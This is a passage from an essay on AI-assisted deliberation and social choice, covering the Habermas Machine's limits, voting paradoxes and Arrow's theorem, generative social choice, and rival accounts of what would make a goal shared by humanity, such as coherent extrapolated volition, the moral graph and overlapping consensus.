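The simulated election is fair only if the model predicts everyone's preferences equally well. Language models can be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language, or who struggle to put their views into words. The Habermas Machine's training data came entirely from the UK and included too few people over 65. Its results were similar in the representative sample of 200, but averages can hide poor predictions for a small group.

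The real votes in steps 5 and 6 correct some of these errors, but not all. In each round, the participants rank only four of the 64 statements the program has drafted. If the model misjudges somebody, the statement that person would have preferred may be among the other 60.

Tessler and colleagues suggest training on more varied data and showing participants what the model predicts about them, so that they can correct it. The system could also ask follow-up questions when its predictions are uncertain, or use voting rules that allow for uncertainty. Showing participants the model's predictions seems the most valuable option, because organisers don't need to know in advance whose views the model will predict wrongly. But it takes time, and Habermolt's users rarely corrected their agents when they had the chance.

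### Who runs the mediator

Whoever runs a mediator chooses the questions, the training data, the model and the voting rule. Tessler and colleagues point out that an operator could adjust the rule to amplify minorities. An operator could just as easily use it to reduce their influence. Tessler and colleagues consider the explicit rule an advantage because outsiders can inspect it, unlike the inner workings of a chatbot. They have also published their questions and data, but they leave open who should train and operate such a system.

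This gap is awkward for a consultation on AI, because the companies best able to build a mediator are the ones the public would be trying to steer. A mediator from Google DeepMind might be fair on how strictly governments should regulate the company, but many people would not believe it was. Some people are wary of any AI in this role. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* describes an "AI penalty", based on a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans on trust and willingness to take part.

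Participants can also try to steer the result. The system assumes that they write sincerely, but a frequent user could learn which exaggerations work. Overstating an objection might work, for example, because revisions favour dissenters. Tessler and colleagues want researchers to try to manipulate the system before anyone relies on it.

As a safeguard, several organisations could run their own mediators on the same opinions and let participants rank the statements without knowing which system wrote them. The session on compulsory voting used a similar setup, with four versions of one system competing. Comparing different organisations' mediators would expose one that was biased towards its owner, but not a bias that all the models share. Low and colleagues found that opinions from agents hosted outside Habermolt, presumably on a wider range of models, were as similar to each other as those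 from Habermolt's own agents.

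## Combining conflicting judgements into one result

People who agree on all the facts about a policy and on which values matter can still disagree about what to do, because they weigh those values differently. Suppose nine people have to choose between three policies on frontier AI: pausing the training of more capable models, requiring a licence for it, or making no new rules. They agree that a pause would reduce the risks most but also delay the benefits most, and that licences would have both effects to a lesser degree and favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. All nine care about safety, benefits and fair competition.

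| Group | People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Pause | Licences | No new rules |
| B | 3 | Licences | No new rules | Pause |
| C | 4 | No new rules | Pause | Licences |

Group A puts safety first, and group B wants some safety without losing the benefits. Group C would rather have no rules, but thinks a pause would at least treat all companies alike.

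### Majorities that form a cycle

Six of the nine (A and C) prefer a pause to licences, five (A and B) prefer licences to no new rules, and seven (B and C) prefer no new rules to a pause. Whichever policy the group adopts, a majority would prefer another. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is coherent, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

Committees choosing among three options often vote on two first, then put the winner against the third. In a cycle, the option that enters last wins. If these nine people start with a pause against licences, the pause wins and then loses to no new rules. An organiser who wanted a pause could hold the vote on the other two first. Whoever sets the order of votes therefore chooses the policy.

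### Majorities that contradict each other

A similar problem arises when a group votes on its reasons. Suppose three voters agree that there should be a pause if and only if advanced AI could be catastrophic and a pause would reduce the danger.

| | AI could be catastrophic | A pause would reduce the danger | There should be a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
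| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Voter 2 expects other countries to carry on despite a pause. Voter 3 thinks a pause would reduce the dangers of AI, but that the dangers are too small to justify one. Each voter is consistent, yet the majority accepts both reasons for a pause and rejects the pause. This is the discursive dilemma, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discussed in 1986. It can occur whenever a group votes on three or more claims that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one of them were removed.

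The group could vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows from them, which here means adopting a pause that two of the three voters oppose. Or it could vote only on the policy, but then it could not give reasons for the result that a majority accepts. Polis and most surveys collect votes on separate statements, so a reader who sees majorities for the first two claims might wrongly infer public support for a pause. A consultation on AI should ask about both the policy and the reasons for it.

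### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could reliably turn individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a rule might be expected to meet:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
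3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets all five conditions. Practical methods either keep the third and fourth conditions and give up one of the others, or ask people for more than a ranking.

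| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Social ordering |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | Independence |
| Schulze method | Independence |
| Majority vote, where everyone's rankings fit a common pattern | Unrestricted domain |
| Median of people's grades | Arrow's assumption that people supply only rankings |
| Adding up welfare, or protecting the worst-off | Arrow's assumption that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences |

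Giving up independence makes some kinds of tactical voting possible. Under the Borda count, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last, even if they consider the rival second-best. When critics pointed this out, Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people.

Grades such as "good" or "poor" avoid Arrow's theorem because they carry more information than a ranking. Arrow acknowledged this possibility late in his life. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a closely related theorem applies if people may have very different thresholds for awarding the grades. That is a risk in a worldwide consultation, where organisers also have to translate "good" into dozens of languages. Polis collects simple grades (agree, pass or disagree), but its group-informed consensus score loses their advantage because votes on other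 statements determine who belongs to which group.

Weakening the second condition helps only to a limited extent. Allan Gibbard studied rules that relax it only for ties. Under these rules, a group that prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, must still prefer the first to the third, but indifference need not carry over. He showed that every such rule that meets the other conditions gives each member of some fixed group a veto. If that group is everybody, the result resembles the consensus rule of many international bodies, under which one objector can block a change.

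Arrow's theorem shows that every rule for combining individual preferences fails for some combination of them, though not necessarily for the combination a particular group has. William Riker therefore went too far in concluding from it that government by the will of the people was an incoherent idea. But the theorem does count against assuming that public opinion contains a single answer that can be measured. Konya and colleagues avoid this assumption by defining the will of humanity as a set of individual preferences. They accept that turning this set into a single decision requires an aggregation rule, and take no firm position on which one.

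### Three rules and three winners

The policy chosen can depend on the rule. Suppose the same nine people also score each policy from 0 to 10 by how good it would be for them.

| Group | People | Pause | Licences | No new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Total for all nine | | **53** | 42 | 43 |
| Lowest individual score | | 3 | **4** | 0 |

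The pause has the highest total welfare, because group A wants it badly and group C barely minds it. Licences win under a rule that protects the worst-off participant, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, because nobody scores them below 4.

The Schulze method selects no new rules. It uses only the rankings and works in three steps:

1. It compares every pair of options and records the size of each majority. No new rules beat a pause with seven votes, a pause beats licences with six, and licences beat no new rules with five.
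2. It links these results into chains, each as strong as its smallest majority. The chain from no new rules through a pause to licences has a strength of six.
3. One option finishes ahead of another if its strongest chain to that option is stronger than the strongest chain back. No new rules finish ahead of licences by six to five, and ahead of a pause by seven to five.

With three options in a cycle, this amounts to ignoring the narrowest majority.

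Rankings leave out how much people care. In the example, the Schulze method treats group A's fear of having no rules as equal to group C's mild preference for having none. This is a serious omission for AI policy, where some people think everyone's survival is at stake and others mainly worry about convenience. But a rule that counts strength of preference works only if one person's 10 means the same as another's, and it rewards exaggeration. If the four people in group C scored no new rules at 10 and everything else at 0, no new rules would have the highest total. Under the worst-off rule, a single member of group A could get the pause by scoring licences at 0.

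Tessler and colleagues give these reasons for caution about welfare rules. A predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried several of these rules, from adding up everyone's welfare to considering only the most dissatisfied participant. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method instead. Rankings make exaggeration harder but don't prevent tactical voting. If group A pretended that licences were its first choice, licences would beat both other policies by five votes to four, and group A would avoid its worst outcome.

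The Schulze method also needs a complete ranking from everyone. On Habermolt, the website where AI agents deliberate for their users, new statements can arrive after agents have voted. Low and colleagues explain that the program inserts each one in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. Like the averages that Polis fills in, this attributes views to people who haven't expressed any.

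There is no neutral way to pick among these rules, but organisers can at least announce the rule before the vote and publish the anonymous rankings and scores afterwards. Anyone could then check whether another rule would have changed the winner. If several reasonable rules select the same policy, the result is much harder to dismiss.

### Whether deliberation prevents cycles

Some theorists reply that cycles come from unexamined preferences and that deliberation makes people's preferences single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along one line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1948, the economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting over such preferences never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the person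 in the middle when voters are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line.

The three AI policies can be ordered from least to most strict as no new rules, licences and a pause. The preferences of groups A and B fit this order, but group C's do not, because its least favourite option is in the middle. If deliberation persuaded group C to prefer licences to a pause, licences would beat no new rules by five votes to four and a pause by seven to two. This would remove the cycle without anyone giving up their first choice. People would then agree that the choice was about strictness, while still disagreeing about how strict the policy should be.

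*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with nine deliberative polls. Participants ranked three to five options on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy, before and after deliberating. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line.

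| Issues | Average change in that share |
|---|---|
| All 13 | +10 percentage points |
| 7 with little earlier public attention | +14 |
| 3 with moderate attention | +12 |
| 3 with high attention | −1 |

The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on how towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share tax revenue. In an experiment within that poll, half the groups discussed tax first and the other half started with a local airport. In both halves, the figure rose mainly while the groups were discussing tax, which is good evidence that discussion caused the change. The effect was stronger among people who finished with more factual knowledge. Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, so people were not simply converging on one answer.

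These results support the theory, but they don't show deliberation removing a cycle, because on all 13 issues one option could already beat or tie with every other option before anyone deliberated. Cycles among the top options may therefore be rare in practice. Deliberation changed which option won the pairwise votes on eight of the 13 issues, so for these groups, whether people deliberated often mattered more than the risk of a cycle.

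AI may also be a hard case. Many people have already heard a lot about it, and the three high-attention issues showed no overall gain. On those issues, the share rose by 8 points among the better-informed participants and fell by 11 among the others. AI policy also involves safety, jobs, competition between companies and rivalry between countries, which are difficult to put on one line. Group C objected that licences favour large companies, but a line from lax to strict has no place for that concern, and a group can avoid a cycle by ignoring a good argument of this kind.

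*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) found in computer simulations that deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Simulations are weak evidence about real people, but committed campaigners on AI could plausibly behave this way. The deliberative polls on AI mostly reported average ratings of separate proposals, which cannot show whether participants' preferences became more single-peaked.

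### Generative social choice

Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed list of options, which somebody has to write. The Brexit referendum, for example, offered voters no intermediate arrangement, even though one might have been more popular. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose having a language model write new options and predict what each participant would think of them. The method produces a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents opinions in proportion to how many participants hold them, rather than selecting one winner. The statements can contradict one another.

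With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The method works as follows:

1. The model looks for a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly. More exactly, it tries to make the lowest rating among those 20 as high as possible.
2. The program adds this statement to the slate, assigns the 20 people to it and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the search with the remaining people until it has five statements.

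The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. If at least 20 people would all rate some possible statement 5 or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement from the slate that they rate 5 or higher. The same rule applies at every other rating level and to every statement anyone could write.

This guarantee is weaker than "every large group is represented" might suggest. For a group of exactly 20, the slate needs to satisfy only one member to pass. The guarantee is stronger for larger groups, because fewer than 20 members can be left below a level of satisfaction they could all have had. Assigning equal numbers of people to each statement also prevents a slate from overrepresenting a minority. Without that requirement, a slate with one statement for each side could pass even if nine people in ten held one view and the tenth held the opposite.

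*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will (2025)* describes generative social choice as the only method so far with provable guarantees of representation. But the proof assumes a model that predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best statement. Fish and colleagues also show that the guarantee can fail if the model can process only a small part of the participants' opinions at once. If opinions have enough structure, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't depend on how many people take part. The method could therefore work for a whole country in principle, although the sample size in their proof grows with the fourth power of the number of statements.

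### How well it works with real models

In August 2024, for a later version of their paper, Fish and colleagues used the method with GPT-4o to summarise 100 Americans' views on abortion in five statements. On a seven-point scale, the model's predictions of people's ratings were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the ratings were as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 thought their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

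Most of this impressive result may be due to the language model and not the voting theory. When the researchers just asked GPT-4o to write five statements from the same opinions, the figure was 78, and a difference of six people could be chance. They also checked each slate for groups whose members would all have preferred a statement from the other slate, by the standard in the guarantee. The largest such group had five people when they checked their own slate and nine when they checked the simple one, both well below the 20 needed for a violation. This suggests their slate was somewhat more representative, but the test compared each slate with only five alternatives.

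A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), examines how much of the guarantee holds if the model makes mistakes. Suppose its predictions can be wrong by up to one point, and the statements it writes win only half as many supporters as the best possible one. The guarantee then protects only groups twice as large, and only from being more than two points worse off than they could have been. The researchers prove that no method could avoid the two-point loss with predictions this inaccurate. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as errors grow. But it depends on the model's largest errors, and the tests with GPT-4o measured average errors, so nobody can yet say how much protection a particular model provides.

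Boehmer and colleagues also limited the total length of the slate and gave larger groups more of the words. They tested this version on three sets of drug reviews and on 41 people's comments from the Polis conversation in Bowling Green. Between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they sampled revealed a group that the slate had failed to represent, compared with 13% to 65% when GPT-4o wrote a slate from a single prompt. But GPT-4o also supplied the ratings in this test, using a different prompt, and the participants never saw the slates, so the results show only that the method does well by a model's estimate of what people want.

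Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that relies less on the model. Participants would vote on the finished slate alongside statements other participants wrote. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a neglected group. This takes participants more time, but it seems well worth it for a consultation that might influence AI policy, because it replaces predicted ratings with real ones.

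A representative slate still leaves the group without a decision. For the nine people in the earlier example, a slate of three statements could simply list a pause, licences and no new rules. The model might help more by writing a fourth option, such as licences that are free for small companies. Group C dislikes licences because small companies can't afford them, so it might prefer this option to a pause. If groups A and B liked it as much as the original licences, it would beat each of the other three options in a pairwise vote. The group would then have a clear winner, even though the original three policies would still form a cycle.

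## What would make a goal shared by humanity

A vote can settle which policy to adopt without showing that people share a goal. In the example of nine people and three policies, licences that are free for small companies might win every pairwise vote, yet group A would still prefer a pause and group C would still prefer no new rules. Proposed standards for a shared goal require either that people agree now, that they would agree if they were better informed, or only that they accept the same terms for their own reasons. Some critics think looking for agreement is a mistake.

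The standards are easiest to compare on a goal that would require someone to give something up. An example would be a "testing rule" that no company may release a frontier model until outside testers have had it for six months.

### A matrix of everyone's wishes

Konya and colleagues start with the individual will, borrowing from Thomas Hobbes, who described the will as the last desire or aversion before an action. They define a person's will as the whole set of considered judgements about possible futures that determine what the person would voluntarily do. The will of humanity is everyone's wills taken together. They do not limit it to the coherent part or to what people decide collectively, because they think it ethically dubious to begin by leaving out some of what a person wants.

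On paper, this becomes a table like the one Polis uses. It has a row for every living person and a column for every item, which can be any statement, picture or video about a possible future. Each cell records how well the item matches the person's will. The fit between person *i* and future *k* is

**fit = sum over all items *j* of w<sub>ij</sub> × m<sub>jk</sub>**

Here w<sub>ij</sub> is how strongly person *i* favours item *j*, and m<sub>jk</sub> is how far item *j* is true of future *k*. A tiny version might look like this:

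| | AI doctors are free for everyone | Most adults have paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1's score | 3 | 1 |
| Person 2's score | 2 | 3 |
| True of future X | 1 | 0 |
| True of future Y | 0 | 1 |

Person 1 fits future X better (3 against 1), and person 2 fits future Y better (3 against 2). The formula alone does not determine which future humanity prefers. That requires an aggregation rule, which Konya and colleagues leave open.

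The sum also depends on who writes the items. If somebody adds the item "Nobody pays to see an AI doctor" and person 2 scores it 2 as well, their fit with future X rises to 4 and overtakes their fit with future Y, although what they want hasn't changed.

Nobody could fill in the real matrix. If every person contributed one item and then spent a year judging an item every ten seconds without sleeping, they would fill 0.04% of the cells. Finishing would take more than 30 lifetimes. Software can predict the missing cells, but this has all the problems of digital twins, so organisers have to decide which parts are worth measuring.

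The matrix has convergent parts, where nearly everyone's judgements agree, and divergent parts, where they conflict. Konya and colleagues give the example of humans not all dying next year as a convergent item, and of Nigeria or China having the world's largest economy in ten years as divergent items. A legislature that passes a few lasting laws could concentrate on the convergent parts. A powerful AI agent that takes millions of actions would need the divergent parts too, because it could not tell from a list of things everyone likes which actions many people would hate.

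On this account, a shared goal is a convergent column. Humanity certainly has some shared goals, but the clearest examples settle few questions. Whether the testing rule is a shared goal is an empirical question. As evidence, Konya and colleagues count only deliberate, voluntary actions whose effect on the future people understand, such as voting in an election. An ordinary opinion poll does not count because the answers have no consequences. This standard seems too strict, since it would rule out most surveys about AI, but it is a good reason to give more weight to consultations whose organisers have promised to act on the result.

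People can also disagree about how to reach a goal they share. Someone who wants no nuclear reactors because they believe reactors cause cancer may have the same goal as someone who wants more of them. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describes rival petitions over whether to change the country's time zone. In small groups, people worked out that they wanted Taiwan to be seen as unique and came up with better ways to achieve that, such as a residency programme.

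### What people would want if they knew more

The will of humanity, as Konya and colleagues define it, includes people's mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) aimed to correct for them. It set out to describe what a superintelligent AI should aim for, if anyone managed to build one that reliably pursued a goal. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

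Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to everyone and to much harder questions. It is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Three quantities limit how far to trust the result:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, whereas other wishes might take years of education to understand, or make no sense to him at all.
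- **Spread** is how unpredictable the extrapolation is.
- **Muddle** is how far the person's wishes contradict one another.

A goal is coherent if many people's extrapolated wishes clearly and strongly support it and few strongly oppose it. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than making something happen. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not filling people's lives with cheesecake. By the same logic, the testing rule would need less agreement than a plan to rebuild the economy around AI. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the system would have to fail visibly and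 safely instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace. By the time he published the essay, he had downgraded his rules about how much agreement is needed, because he worried they would make the starting point too hard to change.

Nobody can check the answer, so anyone who rejects it can be told that a wiser version of themselves agrees. In a 1958 lecture on liberty, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers can bully people by claiming to speak for their "real" selves. Yudkowsky accepted this point where humans are in charge. He argued that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's own view is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He hoped that an AI could be more reliable, and considered appointing a "Last Judge" to approve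 or reject the predicted outcome. But he also doubted that people today should have a veto over the future, since even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

Human institutions can therefore attempt only the shortest extrapolations, such as deliberative polls. In the nine polls that List, Luskin and colleagues analysed, agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, which doesn't suggest that everyone is converging on the same answer.

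A weekend of discussion allows very little reflection, but more reflection might not bring people closer to agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares people today to two walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. They must still be close together, whichever way each of them went, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology has supplied plenty of both, the purposes will matter more. Someone who values pleasure above all might then choose permanent bliss with hardly any preferences left, which would horrify someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying one's preferences.

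Some of today's agreement may also result from conformity. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks humanity is more likely to reach a very good future through partial agreement and trade among people who still disagree.

These arguments are strong reasons not to assume that extrapolated wishes would converge. They matter much less for a goal meant to last a decade, because most people have far less health and wealth than they could use.

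### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also want a target that is wiser than people's current opinions. But they ask people to judge what is wiser, whereas Yudkowsky would have an AI work it out. They define a value as something a person attends to when choosing that also matters to them beyond the choice. When choosing a restaurant for catching up with an old friend, you may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second reflects a value.

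They tested their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans:

1. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. The others concerned a boy who won't do his homework and the weapons that rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves, or about people they admired.
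3. GPT-4 turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit.
4. GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser.
5. If a majority said yes, the program drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The program found the leading values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A value's score rises more when it is preferred to a value that was itself preferred to others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, instead of holding a vote among strangers.

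Participants liked the process, which typically took 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, even though most values did not win. The graph contained only one small cycle. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most among women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part but slipped slightly in a direct count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can recognise experience without anyone naming experts in advance. The result is encouraging but limited, because the value came up in only about 13 of 60 such interviews.

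The main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive text. An easy test would be to show other participants a story in which the change goes in the opposite direction. There were also only about 1,500 judgements, because each participant saw three stories, which leaves at most 15 for the average arrow.

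Participants chose values from other people's scenarios as often as values from their own (38% in both cases). This could mean that the values apply widely, as Klingefjord and colleagues believe, or that they are vague enough to suit almost anything.

The agreement is also narrower than it first appears. A person who begins with "abortion is murder" and one who begins with "pro-choice" may both accept that a chatbot should help a frightened girl find people she trusts. They have agreed on how to advise her, but not on what the law on abortion should be. The interview is designed to steer people away from political positions, and Klingefjord and colleagues say that their method can't settle questions that are basically about who wins and who loses. Whether to adopt the testing rule is partly such a question, because a six-month wait hurts the leading company more than its rivals. The moral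 graph is therefore better suited to shaping a model's behaviour than to setting goals for the people who build it.

### The same terms for different reasons

John Rawls asked how a society could stay stable and just when its citizens have incompatible religions and philosophies. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens accept the same political terms for moral reasons found within their own worldviews, without having to accept each other's reasons.

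Landemore takes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as her model for an AI constitution. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who worked on UNESCO's preparations for it, recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

Rawls distinguished this kind of consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the power to do better. When Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other, they did so on those terms. The testing rule could attract both kinds of support. A safety researcher might back it to prevent a catastrophe, a trade unionist to give workers time to adapt, and a religious believer out of caution about machines that imitate people. A company might back it because it also slows competitors. The first three would probably still want the rule if their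 side gained power. The company might drop it once it had an unbeatable lead, so its support would make the goal look more widely shared than it was.

Tang gives an example from Taiwan's debate on same-sex marriage. One side was arguing about the right of two individuals to marry, while the other was mostly worried about kinship between their families. Once people understood this, legislators could let same-sex couples marry without creating kinship between their families. This solution did not require either side to change its view of the family. It came partly from sense-making and partly from a 2017 ruling by Taiwan's constitutional court that same-sex couples must be able to marry.

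The idea is harder to extend to the whole world. Rawls had a constitutional democracy in mind and counted only views he called reasonable, meaning that their holders are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them. For relations between peoples, some of them not liberal, he proposed less demanding principles, such as keeping treaties and honouring human rights. A worldwide consensus on AI along these lines would probably consist of ground rules, not a full constitution.

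### Agreeing on a place to start

The philosopher William MacAskill would postpone the question of final goals. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that people should aim for a state of society from which they could reach an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will keep options open. Past generations designed utopias that their descendants found repellent, and he expects ours would be no better. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he warned that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone notices them.

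MacAskill does not think solving one urgent problem at a time is enough either, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need a way to rank them. He adapts an idea from Rawls, who listed "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's equivalents for a whole society include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for choosing well later, including institutions in which better arguments tend to win.

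This is the most promising kind of goal to look for across cultures, because people can want these goods for opposite reasons. It also holds up against Forethought's argument about the two walkers, because it requires agreement only while the goods are scarce.

But the goods on MacAskill's list conflict with one another. He asks whether to speed AI up, to cure diseases and create abundance, or to slow it down and invest in wisdom and security. People who want everything on the list can still disagree about that, and so far its items aren't ranked. The testing rule would give up some abundance for some safety, and the goal of keeping our options open doesn't determine how much. That goal also isn't neutral, because someone who believes that their religion has already revealed how to live, or that nobody should ever build superintelligence, has good reason to want certain options closed.

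### The case against seeking agreement

Berlin objected to shared final goals partly because they could lead to tyranny and partly because he thought human values conflict. He held that liberty, equality, mercy and justice are all real values, and that no common scale can settle every conflict between them. In his view, better information would not help, because there is no perfect arrangement to discover. He was not a relativist, since he thought people in very different cultures could recognise one another's values as human ones. He also thought that preventing extreme suffering should come first. A pluralist of his kind could support the testing rule as a safeguard against disaster, but would want its supporters to admit that delay also does harm, perhaps including the deaths of patients whom a model could have helped sooner.

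The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to consensus as an ideal. In her view, conflict is a permanent part of politics, and every consensus leaves somebody out. She argues that presenting a consensus as what reason requires hides the power behind it and makes those who lost look irrational, when they may just have different interests. She wants institutions that turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard over policy but accept each other's right to do so. Her argument also applies to any announcement that "humanity has decided" what AI should do, since a company could use it against its critics just as easily as the reverse.

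Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, apply this argument to AI most fully in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They think much alignment work rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Without the convergence axiom, the question changes from how to align AI with human values to how people can live together.

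The evidence Leibo and colleagues give is that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think, yet many divided societies hold together. People obey a judge they think is wrong because they accept the court, but also out of habit, self-interest or fear of punishment. The researchers therefore want communities to shape the AI systems they use, within wider limits, and authority spread over many overlapping bodies. A comedy-writing assistant, for example, could then take risks that would be unacceptable in technical support.

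They also challenge the most obvious candidate for a shared goal, preventing human extinction. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, but to plan against it, people have to decide which sacrifices are acceptable now and which parts of human life must be preserved. Many cultures put some sacred values above survival. Even people who agree on a plan may wait for others to start, or leave the sacrifices to them.

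All this is a strong argument against treating a goal that people converge on, such as "humans do not all die next year", as a policy. It is a weaker argument against shared goals in general, because the alternative also needs some. Leibo and colleagues rely on widely held norms about procedure and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They would also leave "fundamental safety guardrails" to the base model's provider, and somebody has to decide what those are for every community that uses the model. Tang would like many small AI systems that each serve one community, but also wants them to agree on common rules for dealing with one another.

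Local variation works best for choices whose effects stay local. If one country requires six months of testing for AI models and another requires a week, a dangerous model released in the second could still harm people in the first. Communities need a common rule on questions like this, even if they agree on little else.

### What each side would accept as success

Applied to the testing rule, the accounts set very different standards:

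| Account | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Will of humanity | Nearly everyone supports the rule when they know that their answer will affect what happens |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Better-informed and wiser versions of ourselves would clearly support it, with little strong opposition |
| Moral graph | Most people think that someone who came to hold the values behind the rule would have grown wiser |
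| Overlapping consensus | People with different worldviews support it on moral grounds, and would still do so if their own side became dominant |
| MacAskill's viatopia | It leaves society safer and better able to choose its future later |
| Berlin's pluralism | It prevents grave harm, and its supporters are honest about what it sacrifices |
| Mouffe's adversarial politics | Its opponents can campaign openly for repeal and might win |
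| Leibo and colleagues' patchwork | Companies and countries comply and settle their disputes peacefully, even if many dislike it |

Researchers could measure the first and third of these now, and could observe the last once a rule existed. Nobody can test the second. The fourth becomes clear only when power shifts, which could be too late for AI. But a survey could ask people whether they would want the rule to bind their own country if it were ahead in AI.

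The critics don't require most people to like the rule, but they demand more of what happens once it is in place. A rule with 80% support would not satisfy Mouffe if the other 20% had no way to challenge it. It would not satisfy Leibo and colleagues if companies among that 20% ignored it. This would be a serious problem for frontier AI, where a handful of developers could defeat a goal that billions of people share.

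From a consultation, people who look for agreement need to know how many people support a goal and why, while those who expect disagreement to last need to know who could tolerate the goal, what they would want in return, and whether they would comply if the decision went against them. Most consultations on AI so far have asked people how much they support a proposal. Asking opponents whether they would accept it anyway, and on what conditions, would take only one or two more questions.

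## What people across the world say they want from AI

People in many countries want AI to improve much the same things, above all health care, education and work. They agree less about how to achieve those improvements, and even less about who should be in charge. The evidence comes from opinion polls and Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's worldwide consultation.

### How Global Dialogues works

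Every two months in 2025, about 1,000 people spent roughly half an hour answering questions about AI for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. The project says it wants to build an open record of people's views and experiences, and to inform specific decisions by AI companies and governments. It repeats some questions to track changes, and outside organisations can submit their own.

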